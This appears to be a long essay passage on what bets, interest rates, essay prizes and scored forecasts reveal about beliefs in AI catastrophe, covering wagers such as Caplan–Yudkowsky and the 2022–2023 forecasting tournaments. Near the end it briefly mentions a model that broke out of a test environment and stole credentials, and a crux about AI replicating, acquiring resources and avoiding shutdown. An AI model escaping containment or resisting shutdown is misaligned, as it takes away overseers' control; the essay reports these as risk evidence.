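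If Ana pays $11 for a contract that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, her purchase shows only that she puts the chance above 11%. She would reveal more by naming a price and letting Ben choose whether to buy or sell at it. If she doesn't know what he thinks, her safest price is the one that matches her own probability, because she then doesn't expect to lose on either side of the bet. She should also ask why Ben is so keen to bet, because if he inspects laboratories for a living, his offer is evidence about the probability.

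Money can also make people drop answers they don't really believe. John Bullock and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), paid some Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half, so much of the original gap was probably people giving answers that favored their party rather than answers they believed. Those questions had known answers, but researchers can't pay people today for correct forecasts about 2100 because no one can check them yet.

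### Writing the terms

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good model for the terms of a bet. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. The 4 to 1 odds correspond to a probability of 20%.

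The terms name the official data series and cover awkward cases. Growth counts only if measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession can't decide the bet. Moll posted that clause, which protects his side. MacAskill posted a clause that protects the other side by counting only human beings as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. All payments rise with consumer prices.

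The bet has two weaknesses. The parties haven't yet chosen an arbiter, which is usually easier to do before anyone knows which side will need one. There is also no escrow, so payment depends on five people's reputations for up to eight years.

Even with careful terms, the bet may only become attractive at a probability above 20%. If the economy grows by 15% in a year, the winners will probably be richer anyway, and an extra dollar may matter less to them. If they would value money half as much in that case, the bet is worth taking only if they think the probability is above one third.

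### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that Yudkowsky would be paid first. Caplan gave him $100 when they made the bet (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

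Suppose Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation. Over 13 years, $100 would grow to 100 × 1.02¹³, or about $129. If *d* is the probability of doom, the expected repayment is 200 × (1 − *d*). Yudkowsky gains only if this is less than $129, so *d* has to be above about 35%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much the borrower wants money now:

| Yearly real return the borrower requires | Probability of doom needed to gain |
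|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone short of cash might therefore accept the bet without expecting a catastrophe. A worried person who can get an ordinary loan at less than 5.5% above inflation should take that instead, since they wouldn't have to repay it after extinction either.

The bet also reveals little about what Caplan, the lender, believes. If he could earn 2% elsewhere, the bet is worthwhile for him as long as he thinks the chance of being repaid is above 65%, so it shows only that he puts the combined chance of doom and default below 35%. Caplan considered it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and another reader thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both parties would remember to settle.

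Yudkowsky also warned against reading too much into his bet with Caplan, the best-known bet on doom. After losing two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, Yudkowsky half-jokingly proposed using Caplan's luck to help the world survive. The bet is therefore weak evidence of what either man believed.

A larger bet from 2024 is somewhat more informative. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation. These terms are like a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. Colbourn thought he had roughly a 50% chance of never having to repay, and he expected money to do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than in 2028. Grilo put the yearly risk of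 extinction at one in ten million.

Grilo still had to worry that Colbourn would default. With a 5% return available elsewhere, the bet was worth making if Colbourn paid at least 60% of what he owed, and Grilo expected him to pay 90%. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 but couldn't find a way to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. Escrow would defeat the purpose, because a borrower who must lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the end.

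Several readers pointed out that Colbourn could borrow more cheaply. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income, and that loans against cryptocurrency cost about 10% with no guarantee that the rate would hold. But he mainly wanted to show publicly that he was serious. One reader objected that bets are a worse guide to what people believe when some accept poor odds for publicity. This seems right, although someone willing to pay to publicize the risk of doom presumably takes that risk seriously.

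In 2026 Colbourn also accepted Caplan's old terms, with $250 up front against $500 in 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they should if they took their view seriously. Whether they should depends on how soon they expect the end. A 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.3% a year, which would justify paying only about 0.3 percentage points more interest on a loan. A 50% chance within four years is about 16% a year, so it is harder to explain why someone who expects that doesn't borrow. One explanation is that they would rather spend money on preventing the catastrophe than on enjoying themselves, and will need some left if they succeed.

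### What interest rates can reveal

Investors make a similar choice between present and future money every day, on a much larger scale. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates would rise a lot if investors expected AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth. People have no reason to save if they expect to be dead, and little reason if they expect to be rich, in which case they may want to borrow. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

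In the simplest version of this theory,

*r* = ρ + δ + θ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the benchmark that Chow and colleagues use for AI that goes well, would push it above 30%.

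Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use inflation-linked bonds from four countries and economists' forecasts from 89, and find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. In their original post, from January 2023, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In an interview for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what the theory implies if investors expected a second industrial revolution soon.

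The theory is much less useful for measuring moderate fears of extinction. The table shows how much various beliefs would add to the real interest rate under the formula, if investors thought the risk was spread evenly over the period.

| Investors' probability of extinction | Addition to the real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.12% by 2100 | 0.002 |
| 20% by 2100 | 0.3 |
| 10% within a decade | 1 |
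| 70% within three years | 40 |

Bond prices are strong evidence that investors don't hold the last of these beliefs. But economists can hardly use them to tell which of the first two investors hold, because they can't measure the underlying rate to within 0.3 points. Those two beliefs are the medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 exchange.

The third belief would raise rates by about as much as they have actually risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the natural rate, the real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If fear or hope about AI were the cause, the estimates should have risen when AI news arrived. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the three days around each major AI release and found a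 total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. They attribute about a fifth of the rise since 2020 to news about government deficits and call the rest a puzzle.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in bond yields. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the dates of 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner, and yields didn't clearly move around the other 13.

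Under the simple theory, taken literally, good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or think both doom and unlimited abundance less likely. If the second effect were the only cause, each release would have cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of such an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total would be nearly 3 points, which is more than the 30-year real interest rate that Halperin quoted. Andrews and Farboodi regard the theory's assumptions as implausible and discuss several alternatives.

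One possibility is that the people who set bond prices aren't the people who would gain from AI. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) describes a model in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In models like this, AI moves wealth towards people who own shares, and everyone else has reason to keep saving. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) proposes another possibility, that growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US default didn't move consistently around the releases, which counts somewhat against this.

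Another objection, raised in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth should not be treated as a single thing. People who expected growth would save less if it meant only more of today's goods, but they might save more if it also meant new goods they wanted to afford, such as a drug that added thirty healthy years.

Other market data suggest higher expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and would risk bankruptcy without a matching rise in profits. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond yields might at last be adjusting to this spending. But heavy borrowing for data centres can raise interest rates even if no one expects explosive growth or extinction.

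So low interest rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect a catastrophe within a few years, and weaker evidence about growth. They are also evidence only of what investors believe, which may be wrong. An investor who correctly foresees extinction can't profit from it, so the usual pressure that corrects market mistakes is mostly missing.

### Bets on nearer events

Most bets about catastrophe are on an earlier event that both sides will be around to see. The most famous was made in 1980 between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of resources, and the economist Julian Simon, who didn't. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by about 800 million,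 but all five prices fell after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Ehrlich didn't change his mind. In the 1990s he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, on measures such as temperature and farmland per person. Simon refused because the bets measured the state of the environment instead of human welfare. Simon had been lucky with the dates of the original bet. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010) reran it over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Metal prices were a poor crux because neither man's view of population depended on them.

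The climate modeller James Annan looked for sceptics willing to bet against global warming. Annan and the physicist Richard Lindzen failed to agree on odds and later gave different accounts of what Lindzen had asked for. In 2005 two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, bet Annan $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be cooler on average than 1998–2003. The later period was warmer, but Mashnich and Bashkirtsev didn't pay.

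A bet can also fail because the bettors didn't think to settle a question in advance. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet Steven Pinker $400 that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within six months starting no later than the end of 2020. The terms explained how to count the casualties. COVID-19 caused more than enough, but the winner depended on whether the virus had come from a laboratory. UnHerd reported that the deadline passed without a settlement, and in June 2021 Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, returned to the question of who had won. After the Rootclaim debate, it is hard to think of a judge whose verdict everyone would accept. A clause saying what happens if the cause is still in dispute after two years would have helped.

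Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet on how suddenly AI would improve. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's post from early 2022, records their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. They staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. If an AI won gold, onlookers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, those onlookers should give Christiano only about 1.1 times the weight (92/84).

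At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met the exact terms, but Yudkowsky's forecast had clearly been closer. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were little guide to AI progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder, and Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. Mathematicians had warned him in 2022 that a gold medal might depend on which problems came up.

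Christiano had also written down how the result would change his other beliefs. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is 3 decibans. Few bettors record this, though it is more useful than the stake because it connects the bet to the larger dispute. Christiano nonetheless thought it reasonable for onlookers to update very little, since neither man had studied the question carefully. The two had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that they could settle before the end of the world.

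A bet did change Caplan's mind about what AI can do. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics exams, he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would be able to get an A on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan said that he would probably lose and that AI had improved far faster than he had expected. Three years on, he still scoffs at the idea that AI will drive humans extinct, so his view of extinction must depend on something other than what he thinks AI can do.

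*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet between Caplan and Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. The bet suits someone who expects AI to matter enormously but isn't sure in which direction. Caplan himself decides whether the conditions have plausibly been met, which avoids haggling over statistics but requires a lot of trust.

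There is very little evidence that betting brings people's views closer together. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some pairs of opponents to bet and others just to talk, then measured the gap between their views a year later. The famous cases are a biased sample, since people remember bets with a colourful loser, and even in these cases the losers mostly kept their broader views. The better reason to bet is that both sides have to find an event they predict differently, but opponents can do that without staking anything.

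### Paying for a change of mind

A funder that can't find anyone to bet against can offer a prize for changing its mind. The Future Fund (2022), a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. It published its probabilities and the size of the change it would pay for. For example, it gave a 15% chance that, if people developed human-level AI by 2070, loss of control would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future. An essay that moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000. Those are changes of about 4 and 5 decibans, so the fund was offering at least $100,000 per deciban.

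FTX collapsed that November, before the contest closed, so the offer never got a proper test. It did encourage people to write down their objections. The Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists several essays, including Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and one by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI won't take over by out-planning people.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays, partly so that people who had started work for the first contest could use that work. It had no numerical thresholds, and judges looked for considerations that changed their own beliefs about when transformative AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries. The essay on interest rates by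 Chow and colleagues won one of the two first prizes, and Bates's essay, with its estimate of 1.6%, won a third prize.

A reader noticed that the winning essays mostly argued for less worry and asked how much the foundation's view had changed. Schukraft replied that the foundation had no single view, and that the essays hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their own position, so a winning essay could be excellent without being convincing. The judges also warned that another panel might have chosen different winners.

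Unlike bets, prizes like these reward people for being persuasive rather than for being right, and no one will know for decades whether the judges moved in the right direction. With 135 entries, the most persuasive may be the one whose mistake is hardest to spot. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for the best rebuttal of each winning essay before changing its own estimate. It could also ask every judge to record a probability before and after reading each entry, and publish the results. That would show which arguments changed the judges' estimates and by how many decibans, even if the total change was close to zero.

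## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but many of the people who made one also made forecasts that come due by 2025 or 2030. If one side's shorter-term forecasts turn out to be much more accurate, that may be a reason to trust its view of the long run. The strength of that reason depends on how people set up the comparison and what connects the near questions to the distant one.

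### Setting up a fair comparison

Two sides that want to learn from their record can do it like this:

1. They agree on a list of questions before anyone knows the answers. Each side contributes some that it expects to do well on.
2. Both sides answer every question, at the same time and on the same scale.
3. They group questions that measure nearly the same thing, so that one surprise doesn't count ten times.
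4. Each side writes down what a clear win or loss should do to its probability of catastrophe.
5. When the answers arrive, they score both sides by the same rule. They also score a simple baseline, such as a forecast that nothing will change.

Without an agreed list of questions, someone looking back can pick the ones on which their opponents did badly. A baseline matters because a forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by answering questions about unlikely events that then don't happen.

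People usually leave out the fourth step. Suppose Ana gives catastrophe a 20% chance and Ben gives it 0.12%. They agree that Ana's near-term forecasts have an 80% chance of beating Ben's if catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If Ana wins, the likelihood ratio is 2 (80/40), so Ana rises to 33% and Ben to 0.24%. If Ben wins, the ratio is one third (20/60), so Ana drops to 7.7% and Ben to 0.04%. In both cases their odds still differ by a factor of 208, because both multiply their prior odds by the same ratio. A fair contest can therefore improve both estimates without bringing their odds closer together.

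### How the 2022 forecasters did

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

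The two groups made different mistakes, however. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
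| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The median superforecaster had expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

The four ratios multiply to about 65, or 18 decibans in the experts' favour. That would be decisive if the questions were independent, but anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would have done badly on all four. If the questions all measure the same thing, the experts' advantage is only about the average for a single question, or 4 to 5 decibans.

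The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

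Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The questions are therefore a poor test of a dispute about sudden change, because someone who always predicts that next year will be like this year will score well until a sudden change happens.

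### Whether near-term skill says anything about 2100

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so a reader can't use accuracy on these questions to choose between the higher and lower estimates.

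Accuracy may still be related to views about AI risk. A modest correlation could easily go unnoticed among 169 people, and the overall score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A score based on the AI questions alone might correlate with views about AI risk, but it would rest on a handful of questions that all depend on the same trend.

Even with a strong correlation, we would still need an argument that forecasting two years ahead takes the same skill as forecasting eighty. Most forecasting research covers geopolitical events no more than two years away. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two, but still beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some types of question. That is encouraging, but the study was about slow-moving features of world politics,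 while people disagree about AI because of the possibility of something fast.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the tournament's bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. These predictions can be used to measure skill without waiting to see whether the forecasts come true. The idea is that careful people who look at the same evidence should tend towards the best-supported answer, so someone who understands the question should be able to predict what others will say. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk.

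That result may reflect who took part more than the sceptics' skill. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and everyone guesses that median by choosing a figure halfway, in decibans, between their own estimate and the true median. A person at 1% will guess 1% and get a perfect score, while a person at 20% will guess about 5% and look much less skilled. If the organisers had recruited a group with a median of 20%, the same test would have favoured the worried. Before the tournament began, Karger and colleagues had described good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive".

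Whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters can decide a policy. Clancy asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm, since it may also help people engineer deadlier viruses. Clancy estimates that the yearly extinction risk from such advances is 140 times as high under the experts' tournament forecasts as under the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' figures make faster science a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future must be worth vastly more than that for the risk to outweigh the benefits. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

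The tournament's next results, due in 2030, will do little to settle that question. The experts gave a 1.22% chance that by the end of 2030 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave 0.25%. If no such catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be 1.01. For the ratio to reach 2, about 70 independent questions like this one would all have to resolve without the event happening.

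Other questions due in 2030 should be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9.

### The record on AI up to late 2026

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

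Todd was more bullish than most but still underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

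Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same number of percentage points each year will fall further behind over time.

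Todd's review was done in hindsight and compares formal forecasts with executives' public remarks, so its ranking of the groups is rougher than the tournament's scores. Forecasters do better in other reviews. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 12 or 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

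The people who expected the fastest progress have also scored their own forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the length of coding task AI could handle had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph published with their scenario. That graph contained an error, and the growth was 1.04 times the pace in the model behind it. Todd puts overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario was therefore somewhat too fast, but it was more accurate than most forecasts that sounded more sensible at the time.

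Whether forecasters underestimated AI depends on what they were forecasting. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is well supported for test scores and revenue, but much less so for messy everyday work.

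The biggest forecasting misses were in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem of that kind until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

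In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups of specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

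When an event given a 5% probability happens, that alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since one in twenty such events should happen. People also remember this forecast because it went wrong. But these forecasters score 10 decibans worse on the question than someone who had said 50%, and they had already underestimated the pace of AI progress for several years, which gave them plenty of chances to adjust.

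A 38% forecast on Metaculus in late 2025 looks much better, but it was for a different question. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*, isinlor (2020) had asked whether AI would solve the next problem, not when it would be solved. A forecaster could consistently put 38% on AI solving the next problem and 5% on a solution this year.

### What has happened to the 2023 cruxes

The 2023 project is a better test than most because its participants wrote down both how likely each event was and how it would change their probability of catastrophe. Three of their questions concern what AI can do by 2030. The table shows each group's medians.

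| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 23.75% |
| | Sceptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | Concerned | 33% | 26% | 21% |
| | Sceptics | 19% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
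| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |

The answer to the mathematics question is now effectively yes, though not yet formally. The question covered the Collatz conjecture, the Millennium problems and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both the Millennium and Hilbert lists, as International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes. The rules also require a panel to agree that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI. A panel would very likely agree, because Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him and made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

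The forecasting question is heading the same way. It calls for a contest in 2030 on 100 set questions, half of them backed by long data series, and nobody seems to have run this particular contest early. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Specialised AI forecasters have since caught up with the best humans, and in November 2026 Alexander put general models about six months behind them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months. Such stories are weaker evidence than the scores, because founders whose AI lost money have less reason to mention it.

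The evaluators' question matters most because it was the best shared crux and a yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold. For a yes, METR or a similar group would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. The model that broke out of a test environment and stole credentials doesn't qualify, because stealing credentials isn't the same as copying itself or resisting shutdown. No evaluator appears to have announced such a conclusion, and the question stays open until the end of 2030.

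No one appears to have surveyed the 22 participants again, so we don't know whether they reacted to an AI solving a famous problem as they said they would. Asking them would take an afternoon. Rosenberg and colleagues expected to learn much more in 2030 about which side forecasts better, but they left open how much that should increase anyone's trust in the better side's forecasts about 2100.

### Whether the sceptics should now be more worried

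Someone might argue that the sceptics should raise their estimates of the risk because they have been wrong about AI for four years. The sceptics can reply that they never disputed what AI would be able to do. In 2023 they were about as sure as the concerned group that powerful AI would exist by 2100.

The 2023 forecasts support the sceptics up to a point. The sceptics gave the mathematics question twice the probability that the concerned group did, so they win by a factor of 2 on that question. If AI also wins the forecasting contest, the concerned group will gain a factor of 1.7, which leaves the two almost level. These were ten-minute forecasts by eleven people on each side, so they can't support any conclusion stronger than a near tie. But nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and a reader who knew only how badly superforecasters did there would have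 expected the sceptics to lose by a wide margin.

The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was also lower if a famous problem was solved than if it wasn't. Some of them may have thought that an AI doing mathematics for people is still under control. Whatever their reasons, the proof shouldn't alarm them, given their own estimates.

By their own estimates, the sceptics should raise their probability of catastrophe somewhat. A yes on mathematics multiplies the median sceptic's probability by 1.2, and a yes on forecasting would double it. If the two were independent, a sceptic who started at 0.10% would move to roughly 0.24%.

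Some sceptics have another reason to raise their estimates if dangerous AI now looks likely to arrive sooner than they expected. One wrote that their view would be substantially different if the question covered the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, so their low estimate depends on dangerous AI arriving late. Suppose a sceptic expected it in 2080, with the same small risk every year after that, adding up to 0.12% by 2100. If it now looks likely to arrive in 2040, there are 60 years of risk instead of 20, and the total becomes 0.36%. The total should be higher still if an early arrival leaves people less time to prepare. A sceptic who thinks AI will have no motive to harm anyone does not have this reason to change their estimate.

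The errors may also count against the sceptics' method of starting from the observation that the world changes slowly, which has worked badly for AI. Suppose a sceptic arrives at a risk of 0.12% by giving the concerned side's whole picture a 0.5% chance of being right, with a risk of 20% if it is right and 0.02% if it is wrong. If recent progress was three times as likely if that picture is right as if it is wrong, its chance of being right rises to 1.5% and the overall risk to 0.32%. The factor of three is a guess, though it is close to the average ratio in the 2022 tournament.

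Each of these routes raises the sceptic's estimate by a factor of two or three, or 3 to 5 decibans. The routes overlap, so a sceptic shouldn't multiply the increases together. A sceptic who hasn't changed their estimate in response to the last four years is probably making a mistake, but one who has gone from 0.12% to 0.3% has made a fair adjustment and is still far below 20%.

Some people think the Riemann proof is much stronger evidence than that. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that people had named it in advance. The best-known example is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computers to do it. But Bostrom used the story to show how a harmless goal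 could lead to disaster, not to predict that the first AI able to find a proof would be dangerous. The 2023 project did name the event in advance, with probabilities, and neither group's median moved by more than about one deciban.

The proof would be stronger evidence if the ability behind it extended well beyond mathematics and coding. Understanding AI raises the possibility that it doesn't, and that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, and asks why the predicted growth and job losses haven't followed. His question is fair, but the lack of growth and job losses is so far only weak evidence against the concerned side. Todd, who gave a significant chance to human-level AI by 2030, also expected most of the economy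 to carry on as normal for a while. If both sides expected little economic change by 2026, the likelihood ratio for that observation is close to 1.

A more useful test is whether AI that is this good at mathematics speeds up AI research. Both sides could write down now how fast they expect AI to improve over the next two years, and what they would conclude if they were wrong.
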